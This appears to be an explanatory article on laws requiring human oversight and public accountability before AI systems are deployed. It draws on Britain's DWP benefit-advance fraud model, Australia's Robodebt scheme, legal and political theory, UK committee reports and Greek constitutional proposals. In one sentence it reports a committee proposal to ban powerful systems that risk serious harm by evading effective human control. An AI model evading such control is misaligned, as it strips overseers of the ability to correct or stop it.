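# Legal requirements for human oversight and public accountability before AI systems are deployed

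## Human oversight, public accountability and the decision to deploy

Some laws and legislative proposals forbid an organisation to put an artificial intelligence (AI) system into use without human oversight and public accountability. Human oversight means that identified people can understand, monitor, override and stop the system. Public accountability means that someone has a duty to explain the decision to use the system and justify it to a body that acts for the public and can impose consequences. Legislators mostly aim these rules at systems that bear on consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to work, housing, credit, education, health care, insurance or public services. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a condition of selling and using certain systems. Canada requires federal departments to score a system's impact before they use it. In Greece,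 two proposals would add clauses on AI to the constitution.

These rules address two questions that people often confuse: who reviews an AI system's decision about a particular person, and who is accountable for the decision to deploy the system, meaning to release it or use it at all. A country can answer either question without answering the other, as a fairly small British system shows.

### A model that scores requests for benefit advances

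The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The National Audit Office (NAO) reports in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the department has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent.

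DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, describes the system. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests. It uses data from each new claim as it arrives to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. A DWP employee reviews the available information on high-risk requests and approves or declines the advance. The department adds a control group of randomly chosen requests to these cases, and the employee sees no risk score and does not learn that the model sent the case.

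DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates that it lost between nothing and £60 million of that to fraud and error. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, says the model scored about a million people in one year. Few of them lost an advance because of it. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which summarises a letter from the department's most senior official, reports about 7,000 rejected requests and less than £5 million saved over three years.

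DWP lists no third party in its description, so it appears to have built the model itself, which would make it both provider and deployer. A provider (a "developer" in American statutes) develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service, while a deployer uses the system in its own work. They are usually separate organisations, such as a software company and an employer that buys its tool for sorting job applications. The company knows how it trained the tool, and the employer knows which applicants the tool affects, so legislators have to decide which duties to give each.

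### Gates, switches and command

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated process as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define these terms by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. This contribution is constitutive, and the person works as a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. This contribution is corrective, and the person works as a switch. The difference can be small in practice. For example, an operator is in the loop if a computer waits for approval before acting, but on the loop if the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within thirty seconds.

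Under this test the DWP employee is a gate, at least for refusals. The department states that a human always intervenes and decides. Yet DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), compares the waiting time of flagged claimants with that of people whose requests are approved automatically. The department's statement therefore describes only part of the process. Employees review the flagged cases and the random sample, but the department pays many other requests without anyone looking at them. This arrangement is probably right, since a wrongful refusal hurts the claimant more than a wrongful payment does.

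Baum and Laux divide corrective involvement further by its timing. In synchronous involvement, someone watches the system run and can step in before an output takes effect. In asynchronous involvement, someone studies past results and changes how the system will behave in future. Anticipatory involvement means setting limits in advance and revising them with experience. DWP's fairness assessment is an example of asynchronous correction. Its analysts found that the model flagged people who are not UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although caseworkers then rejected the two groups' flagged requests at the same rate. Some older age groups were also more likely to be flagged, and their flags were less often correct. The department decided to retrain the model, which did not help the people it had already flagged.

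The caseworkers could not have found this pattern because they did not know that a model had chosen the cases, and so could not oversee it. There is a sound reason not to tell them, which is to protect them against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This arrangement can allow meaningful human review, in which a person with the authority, information and time to change an individual decision considers it afresh. Somebody else has to oversee the system.

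Baum and Laux draw the same distinction in general terms. They hold that an overseer must be systematically prepared, and able to monitor operations consciously and intervene to reduce risk substantially. By this standard, an employee who has to click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is not an overseer. They conclude that a well-prepared person who can intervene when needed can protect people better than one who approves every case perfunctorily. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the forms of oversight to risk differently, with a human in the loop for high and medium risks and a human on the loop for low ones. Their scheme is easier to administer, but it assumes that the person approving each case is paying attention.

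Kandikatla and Radeljić add another form of oversight, the human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives. The idea is useful, but their example of a researcher who approves or rejects an AI system's predictions in a clinical trial blurs it, because that researcher looks much like another gate. Full command means the power to decide whether the system runs, for what purpose and when it stops. Nobody handling an individual advance at DWP has that power. In its description, the department assigns responsibility to the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, and the fairness assessment records the department's own conclusion that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running.

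### To whom the department answers

An organisation that approves its own system has exercised command, but it has not necessarily accounted for that decision. The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional body. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct. If the judgement is unfavourable, the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because without that possibility the actor is merely handing over information.

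On 4 December 2025, DWP's top officials appeared before the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs that examines public spending. In the transcript, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), the chair asks how the department knew the model was value for money when it had no estimate of the cost. Another member asked about the excess flags on older claimants and foreign nationals. Neil Couling, the director general responsible, explained that pensioners and people from abroad usually cannot claim Universal Credit, but that some legitimately can, and the model flags them anyway. An earlier committee report had found that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", as the legal charity Public Law Project recounts in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. After that criticism, the department promised to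 publish its analyses of bias. The committee cannot order DWP to switch off the model, so its sanctions are mostly publicity and political pressure.

A forum may also learn very little from the answers to its questions. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives none of these figures and says that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the department's description of the advances model only if a caseworker's check on an advance does not count as an investigation.

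When an AI company posts a safety report on its website, an actor gives some explanation of its conduct. If no law or contract requires the report, the company has no obligation to explain itself and can omit what it likes or stop publishing next year. The report is addressed to the public at large rather than to a particular forum. Readers can send questions but have no right to an answer. Journalists may criticise the company, but no body is responsible for reaching a judgement, and any consequences depend on whether customers or investors care. Bovens does allow for informal accountability, including a voluntary audit or televised questioning, but he objects that transparency alone need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. DWP's published description has the same limits when read alone. The department withheld seventeen of its entries under a freedom of information exemption,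 including the model's architecture and how often the department uses it.

It can be hard to decide who should appear before the forum, because a policy passes across so many desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its most senior official, every member collectively, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. Parliament's committee chose the most senior official and called the permanent secretary. The opposite temptation is to blame the person nearest the outcome. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning about the "moral crumple zone", where a human in the loop absorbs the blame for failures that began in an opaque system. A caseworker can fairly answer for a careless refusal, but not for a model that flags too many older claimants.

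### When a system counts as deployed

A duty that applies "before deployment" needs a clear deployment date, but DWP uses "deploy" inconsistently. In its July 2025 assessment, it calls the advances model the only machine learning model "deployed at scale into live service", which places deployment after the trial. In December Couling used "deploy" for the trial itself, telling MPs that the department would probably "deploy" two more models, one for undeclared partners and one for self-employed earnings, to see whether they were worth expanding. At the same hearing the permanent secretary, Sir Peter Schofield, classed the advances model as "test and learn", three and a half years after it went live.

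Pilots matter because they involve real people. Public Law Project reports that DWP admitted its pilot algorithm "did not work very well at first" and should have gone to a small group before the wider rollout. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing another model to pick Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all decisions. A statute that exempts pilots gives an organisation a reason to keep calling its system a pilot, while one that covers every pilot in full requires the organisation to justify the system before it has much evidence of how the system performs. Limiting the size and length of trials is one way to address both problems.

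Other starting points would apply to different organisations. A duty that begins at sale falls on the provider while it still controls the product, but it would not cover the advances model, which nobody sold. A duty that begins at public release suits a general-purpose model that anyone can use, but it does not cover the developer's internal use before release. A duty that begins at first use falls on the deployer, which is closest to the people affected but by then may be unable to change the design of a system it has bought.

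Updates raise the question again, because a retrained DWP model may flag different people. Treating every retraining as a new deployment slows down corrections, including those that reduce unfairness, but ignoring updates lets an organisation get approval for one system and run another. Legislators usually compromise by covering only "major" or "substantial" changes, terms that then need a definition.

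### What kind of rule, and when it applies

The same sentence about human oversight has a different force depending on where it stands.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional principle | Courts, where they can review legislation; some principles have little effect until parliament passes a law to carry them out | A special procedure, such as a larger majority, a second vote after an election or a referendum |
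| Statute | Courts, and any regulator or prosecutor the statute empowers; sometimes the affected person can sue | An ordinary vote of the legislature |
| Regulation made under a statute | Usually a ministry or agency; courts can strike the regulation down if it exceeds the statute | A decision of the ministry or agency, often after consultation |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody directly, unless a contract or a law against misleading statements applies | A decision of whoever made it |

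(European Union "regulations", such as the AI Act, belong in the second row because the Union's legislature passes them.) Britain has no single constitutional document, and Parliament can change any of its rules by an ordinary vote. The advances model is covered by a statute, the Equality Act 2010. The Act requires public bodies to have due regard to equality, and people can go to court over a breach. DWP's promise to publish its fairness analyses is weaker than this statutory duty. Couling told the committee that he had renamed them "effectiveness" assessments, and he needed nobody's consent to do so. Government-wide policy also calls for publishing descriptions of algorithms, but MPs found only 125 records in 2026, and the responsible ministry conceded that expected cases were missing, as Global Government Forum reports in *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’,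 say MPs*.

The timing of a requirement is a separate choice from its legal form. An ex ante requirement must be met before deployment, while an ex post remedy operates after a decision or harm has occurred. Nearly all the checks on the advances model have been ex post. A claimant can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). The committee hearing also came after the fact. DWP first published detailed fairness results in July 2025, more than three years after the model went live. Appeals could not have filled that gap, because if the model wrongly flags someone and a caseworker then pays them, they have lost perhaps a day but have no refusal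 to appeal against.

Requiring accountability before deployment is hard to reconcile with Bovens's view that accountability is retrospective by nature, since an actor accounts for what it has done. He distinguishes accountability from prior consultation and from control, which covers any means of directing conduct. An agency that licensed AI systems without asking for reasons would control deployment but make nobody accountable. However, Bovens also describes Danish ministers who must explain their position to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels, and must change it if the committee is unconvinced. A prior requirement for AI could work in the same way. DWP would have had to defend its plan before a forum in early 2022, and the forum could have refused. The forum would have had less evidence, though, because the figures on age and nationality came from running the model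 on real claimants.

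## Why the law might require an answer before deployment

Requiring an organisation to defend an AI system before using it costs money and delays any benefits. Lawyers, political philosophers and economists have given different reasons for accepting the expense and delay. Some of these reasons apply only to governments, while others also apply to companies that release products. An Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts is a good case for testing them, because it harmed hundreds of thousands of people and a royal commission later worked out how ministers and officials came to approve it.

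### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and grew to full scale in 2016. By law, a claimant's benefit for each fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight, but the tax office recorded earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. A computer compared the tax records with what people had reported to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, and Centrelink wrote to those whose records did not match. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as actual earnings.

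A shop worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other half with no earnings. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt, even though every report to Centrelink was correct. People who move on and off benefits usually have uneven earnings, so the method went wrong for the people it covered. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, and anyone could have found the error by hand.

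When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, calculated that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

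The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in early 2015 left the warning out and said that no new legislation was needed. In 2018 the department received draft advice from a law firm that the method was unlawful, and did not have it finalised. The government did not ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion until 2019. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed it to mislead his colleagues because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. Morrison rejects the finding.

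From 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual appeals that averaged income could not prove a debt. Centrelink did not appeal those rulings but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants were unlikely to hear of them. The practice stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Claimants who appealed could get a meaningful human review of their own debts, but the reviewer could not make anyone justify the scheme itself.

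Australia had a checkpoint before deployment, and it was one of the most senior possible, because cabinet approved the scheme. The checkpoint failed because cabinet's information about the scheme's legality came from the people proposing it. If a statute had only required the department to certify that its own system was lawful, the department would probably have done so. A duty to publish the legal basis, or to obtain an opinion from a lawyer outside the department, would have been more likely to expose the legal problem.

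Holmes made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. Under the framework, departments would tell people about their use of automation, give them a clear route to review, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The government accepted nearly all the recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on the framework in November 2024. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. The amendments do not require organisations to justify a system before using it.

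The personal consequences came late and were fairly mild. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Those still in the service received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, while those who had left received no formal sanction. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

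### Due process when programmers write the rules

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process*, published seven years before Robodebt began, explained why appeals are a poor remedy for faulty software. When an American agency decides something about one person, due process entitles that person to notice and a chance to be heard. When it makes a general rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments, which stand in for thousands of separate hearings. Software that determines benefits does both at once. It decides individual claims, and it also makes rules, because programmers routinely change the substance of legal text when they translate it into code. The public never gets to comment on the altered rules, and claimants often get no usable explanation of how the software produced the result.

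Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, report that Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules on which the public had never had a chance to comment. The system ended the health coverage of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. It also made caseworkers ask food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

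A hearing could in theory expose such an error, but Citron points to an obstacle in the test American courts use to decide how much procedure a person is due. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the person's interest, and the mistakes that extra procedure would prevent, against the cost of that procedure. Suppose an expert would charge $200,000 to find a fault in the code, and the fault has cost one claimant $3,000. For that claim alone, hiring the expert is not worth the money. But if the same fault has cost 5,000 people $3,000 each, the total loss is $15 million. Citron wants courts to take those other people into account.

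She also wants agencies to find faults earlier. Independent policy experts would write hypothetical cases with known correct answers, and the agency would run them through the software before launch, during implementation and after every policy change. The contractors who built the Colorado system and a similar one in Texas did not test them adequately before launch. One test case with uneven earnings would have exposed the fault in Robodebt.

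Cost and delay are the obvious objections. Citron replies that testing is mostly a fixed cost, and that finding a defect before launch is cheaper than uncovering it one case at a time. This is convincing where a system repeats the same error thousands of times. The harm from a delay depends on what the system achieves. Judging by the savings reported for DWP's advances model, a six-month review before launch would have cost roughly £800,000 at most, whereas six months without a tool that detects cancers early could lead to deaths. A sensible statute would therefore set deadlines for the reviewer and let urgent systems start under supervision.

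Another objection is that keeping people in charge of decisions preserves their prejudices. Citron concedes that a prejudiced official may harm one group more consistently than a coding error would. She would automate only rules that require no discretion and have officials record their reasons when they apply the others. She also recommends training hearing officers about automation bias and making them explain their reliance on the computer. Experiments on human overseers only partly support the hope that these measures would work.

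### Expertise and reasons

Calo and Citron later argue that an agency undermines its justification for holding power when it hands decisions to software its officials can neither understand nor adjust. The American constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Congress cannot master every subject or react to every change, so it delegates some of that power to agencies, and courts tolerate this because agencies have expertise and can adapt. An agency that relies on such software gives up both qualities, and Congress could hire the software company itself instead.

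Their main example comes from Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm. The system cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and in many instances lacked the expertise to detect its errors. A better appeals process would have restored some people's care, but the state would still have been making decisions with a system it did not understand. The argument therefore implies that an agency should show that it understands a system before relying on it.

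Calo and Citron admit that their examples come from lawsuits and may be either the worst cases or just the few that came to light. They also accept that officials could become experts in their own systems. A deeper difficulty is deciding what it means for an official to understand a system. An official can know how often a model errs, and for whom, without being able to follow its calculations, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody has fully explained. It seems more reasonable to require evidence of how well a system performs than to require officials to understand it completely.

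Coglianese (2021) is more optimistic, arguing in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that administrative law can accommodate automation without a complete transformation, and that automation will advance the law's democratic values if agencies implement it responsibly. He suggests that algorithms may even serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, although an automated state may lack empathy. But his optimism depends largely on responsible implementation. Somebody has to establish that an agency has met that condition, and the best time to do so is before the agency replaces staff such as nurses.

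Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law at Yale, bases the legitimacy of official power on reasons. In *Small Things Like Reasons Are Put in a Jar* (2001) and related work, he argues that an official who exercises power over someone owes that person a justification that a reasoning adult could assess. Without one, the official treats the person as an object to manage. Courts can also test the reasons an official gives. But officials can write their reasons after deciding, and a language model can now write a fluent justification for almost any outcome. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) lists the inability to take part in democratic reason-giving among the concerns specific to AI, separate from older concerns about error, bias and procurement.

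Mashaw's argument is easier to apply to deployment than to single decisions. It may be impossible to explain exactly why a complex model gave one claimant a high score, but the people who chose the model can still explain what problem they wanted to solve, what alternatives they considered and what error rate they were willing to accept. The model's complexity does not excuse them if they cannot.

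### Publicity, domination and having a say

Democratic theorists start from publicity, the requirement that people who live under a rule can know the rule and the reasons for it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who holds that those who design and deploy powerful algorithms owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the power exercised over them is legitimate. Where explaining every calculation is infeasible, Abiri would accept published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a credible way to have a decision reconsidered.

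Governments are sometimes right that fraudsters will exploit what they publish. That risk justifies withholding from the public the exact signals a model uses, while showing them to an auditor or court. It does not justify hiding a system's existence or purpose, and a Dutch court objected to the secrecy of a welfare-fraud system called SyRI. The principle of publicity supports disclosure by the day a system starts, since people would otherwise live under rules they could not know, but it does not by itself require anyone's permission to start the system.

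The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a stronger ground for prior control. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when someone else can interfere in that person's choices arbitrarily, meaning without being forced to respect the person's interests. A slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could give one tomorrow. On this view an unaccountable system can wrong people before it makes a mistake. Compensation after an injury cannot remove that wrong, although a reliable threat of having to pay it may restrain whoever holds the power. Lazar adds that a justification of algorithmic power has to cover what its holders use it for, which is mainly where accuracy helps, as well as how they exercise it and whether they are the right people to hold it.

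Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that if the mere capacity to interfere made people unfree, nearly everyone would be unfree, because any group of neighbours could gang up on somebody. They would measure freedom by how probable interference is. Their reply has some force, and it suggests imposing requirements before deployment only on systems whose operators hold real power over people with few alternatives, such as those who depend on a benefits office. A job applicant rejected by one employer can usually try another, unless all the employers use the same screening software.

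A regulator with the power to forbid AI systems could use that power arbitrarily. It could also fall under the influence of the industry it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Large AI companies can afford approval procedures that would ruin a small rival. Statutory criteria, published reasons, short deadlines and a right for outsiders to challenge approvals in court reduce these dangers, though none removes them. Keeping liability in place after approval also helps, because a captured regulator then cannot protect a company from lawsuits by people it injures.

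Some theorists go further and claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a woman choosing among four suitors affects all four lives, yet none of them deserves a vote on her choice. A general-purpose AI model affects people all over the world, so the principle would require a worldwide electorate, which no parliament could organise. The principle works better if a say means a right to receive information, comment and object, or if it belongs only to people over whom the system's operator exercises authority. Welfare claimants qualify on either reading, and asking some of them about their earnings would have given Centrelink a great deal of useful information.

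### What a private company owes

Due process under the US Constitution restrains governments, so it does not require a company to hold a hearing before it releases a model. The argument about delegated expertise does not require one either, because no legislature delegated anything to the company. Mashaw's theory also concerns official power. All three can still affect a private developer indirectly, because an agency can refuse to buy a system if the developer will not explain it or submit it to tests.

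Legislators can also impose similar duties by statute. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) recommends that regulators be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals have a meaningful opportunity to challenge adverse decisions. It presents the due process tradition as a guide for these safeguards, which makes the proposal a policy choice for the legislature.

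Abiri would hold private developers to a democratic standard because their products influence what people can say and learn. Private firms have tried to earn acceptance by imitating public institutions, most famously through Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews decisions about online posts. Abiri thinks good procedure can justify how a company uses its power without settling why the company should have it. In an earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) presents a thought experiment in which citizens draft principles through hearings and assemblies, and developers must train their most capable models on them. This would give the public a say over how models behave, but developers could still decide when to release them.

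Companies can object that such duties infringe their freedom to do business and to speak. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business but permits proportionate limits, and makers of medicines and aircraft have long needed approval before they sell. The speech objection is harder to answer in the United States. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The case concerned opinions about content, so it does not settle whether a state may require companies to report a hiring tool's error rates. Using software to reject tenants is conduct, which legislatures routinely regulate, while a developer who publishes code has a stronger claim to be speaking. Government departments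 have no comparable claim against their own legislature.

Non-domination is therefore the most direct democratic argument for regulating a private release, and it is strongest where people cannot avoid the product. The case for regulation has to rest mainly on harm when many companies could supply the model and anyone could decline to use it.

### When liability is not enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability after harm occurs with safety requirements that the state sets in advance. Liability gives firms a reason to be careful, because they may have to pay damages. If courts always made firms pay for the harm they caused, and firms could always pay, liability would often be enough.

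Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $40 million precaution would remove the risk entirely. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so the precaution leaves society $60 million better off. But the firm has only $1 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. It would be spending $40 million to save $10 million, so it declines. In general, a firm that cares only about liability buys a precaution costing *c* when

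*c* < *p* × min(*H*, *A*),

where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *A* is what the firm can pay. In this example the firm would need assets of more than $4 billion before it took the precaution willingly.

Large assets do not solve the problem if victims cannot sue successfully. If a firm could pay the whole $10 billion but expected to be liable in only 30% of cases, its expected loss would be $30 million and it would still decline. People often do not know that an AI system affected them, or cannot prove which company in a chain of suppliers caused the harm. When many people each suffer a small harm, it also goes unpunished, because few of them will find a lawsuit worthwhile.

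Shavell also gives two reasons to rely on liability. First, firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. If the true probability in the example were 0.2%, the expected harm would be $20 million, and a regulator who required the $40 million precaution would waste $20 million. Second, liability is cheaper to administer, because courts act only when someone brings a claim, while a regulator has to supervise every firm, including the careful ones. Shavell therefore favours combining liability with regulation. Compulsory insurance could also encourage care, because insurers would charge careless firms more, but insurers struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened.

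Shavell's model fits private companies better than governments. A department does not go bankrupt, and the officials who approve a scheme do not personally pay its victims. Australian taxpayers bore the cost of Robodebt, so the threat of damages gave those officials little reason to be careful. Shavell's reasoning also supports only a safety rule, which a confidential inspector could enforce. The case for a public explanation has to come from the democratic arguments.

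A review before deployment can catch some defects, despite the objection that nobody, including regulators, can predict what a new system will do. Robodebt's lack of legal authority and its faulty arithmetic, for example, were visible on paper. Other defects, like the British advances model's uneven flagging, appear only in use. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but expensive to change by the time they are obvious. Defects that appear only in use therefore call for a limited trial that somebody has the power to stop.

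### The British committee's case for prior approval

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recently favoured acting earlier, after an inquiry that received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), describes existing protections as "patchy and confused". People may not know that an AI system has affected them, which makes it hard to seek a remedy. The committee also objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, who have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks.

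The Joint Committee on Human Rights' complaint about timing is close to Shavell's. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), explains that British laws that could cover AI apply mainly after a system is deployed. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. The AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the data protection and equality regulators have no power to refuse or pre-approve an AI product.

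The committee wants an AI Bill that would set stricter duties for riskier systems. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and everyone in the supply chain would have to investigate and reduce risks according to their role. Deployers of systems with significant effects would have to disclose what they use and why. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish breaches. For decisions about individuals, the committee wants stronger safeguards under data protection law and says that merely having a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement.

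The committee would ban some uses of AI altogether. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these include subliminal techniques and the inference of emotions. The committee would also ban very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading effective human control. Ministers would consult the public on the details.

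Approval by an independent regulator would address the weakness that Robodebt exposed in cabinet approval, because the people proposing a system would no longer judge their own evidence. This would work only if the regulator could obtain documents that a department would rather withhold. The committee lists regulators' resources and technical expertise among the current problems, and a new regulator would need both. The number of systems needing approval would also depend on how the Bill defines "high risk", which could cover a handful of systems or thousands.

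A second committee has since reached a similar view about the most capable models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, names ten gaps in British safety arrangements, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. This committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, should have the final say on which risks society accepts. That argument concerns democracy as well as safety, and it is a reason for elected ministers to decide which risks are acceptable even if a specialist regulator judges each application.

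The government promised legislation for the most powerful models in 2024. The campaign group Glitch notes in *AI* that this year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, contained no AI Bill and announced a "Regulating for Growth Bill" instead. Ministers had until 14 November to respond to the human rights committee but had published no response when campaigners wrote to the prime minister, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the group posted on 1 December.

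## Greece: two proposed constitutional clauses on AI

Two Greek parties have each proposed a constitutional clause on AI, whereas the British committees want an ordinary statute. The parties are New Democracy, the conservative party in government, and PASOK, a centre-left opposition party. Only PASOK's proposal mentions human oversight.

### The wording

New Democracy's text is a single sentence. It says AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", in the Associated Press translation published by Newsday, and calls for mitigating AI's risks and realising its advantages. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis presented it in May 2026, and his party submitted it to parliament on 2 June. The party's explanatory report, *Αιτιολογική Έκθεση*, offers the sentence only as a direction for the revision and leaves open whether it belongs in Article 5 (personal freedom),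 Article 5A (access to information) or a new Article 5B. MPs later voted on it as Article 5B.

The Greek verb *οφείλει* means "is obliged to", and its subject is AI. Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so a court would have to work out whose duty this is. The English "ensuring that risks are mitigated" is a little stronger than the original *ώστε* ("so that"), which introduces a purpose or result and does not clearly create a second obligation.

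In a speech to MPs, PASOK's leader, Nikos Androulakis, said his party wants "constitutional guarantees of transparency, accountability, and human oversight in artificial intelligence systems", according to the English translation of an agency report in Euro2day's *Androulakis*. The party also says technology must serve humanity and democracy and not operate at the expense of citizens' freedom and autonomy. This is a point in a party programme, not a drafted article. A formal proposal needs the signatures of fifty MPs, more than PASOK has.

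### Two parliaments and 180 votes

Amending the Greek constitution takes two parliaments, with an election between them. As Protothema's *Step by Step* explains, the first parliament chooses which articles may be amended, in two votes at least a month apart, and the next one decides their content. The majority the second parliament needs, out of 300 seats, depends on how the first one voted.

| Votes in favour before the election | What the next parliament needs |
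|---|---|
| At least 180 in both votes | 151 votes |
| At least 151 in both votes, but fewer than 180 in one or both | 180 votes |
| Fewer than 151 in either vote | Nothing: the proposal has failed |

On 27 July 2026, most of the government's proposals received between 158 and 161 votes, according to News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026). The official minutes, Βουλή των Ελλήνων's *Πρακτικά Βουλής* (2026), record 161 votes for the AI article and 94 against, with 39 MPs answering "present". In the second vote, on 16 September, 161 MPs voted for it and 95 against, with 37 answering "present", according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The article therefore goes to the next parliament, where it needs 180 votes.

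Skai.gr explains that "present" in this ballot meant taking no position for now. The July figures support that reading. On the government's new budget rule, for example, 133 MPs voted no and only one answered "present". About forty MPs were therefore willing to reject much of the package but answered "present" on AI. If the parties are of similar size after the election and those MPs vote yes, the article would get about 198 votes.

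The opposition had a tactical reason to withhold its votes. If the proposals received 180 votes in the current parliament, a government with a bare majority after the election could write the new articles alone. Theofilos Xanthopoulos of the left-wing party SYRIZA told parliament that this would let any government tailor the constitution as it pleased. Androulakis called the government "untrustworthy". PASOK wants a rule that the second parliament, which writes the new articles, always needs 180 votes.

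The two proposals can still be combined because the next parliament decides the content. If 180 MPs agreed, they could open Article 5B on New Democracy's initiative and write PASOK's guarantees into it.

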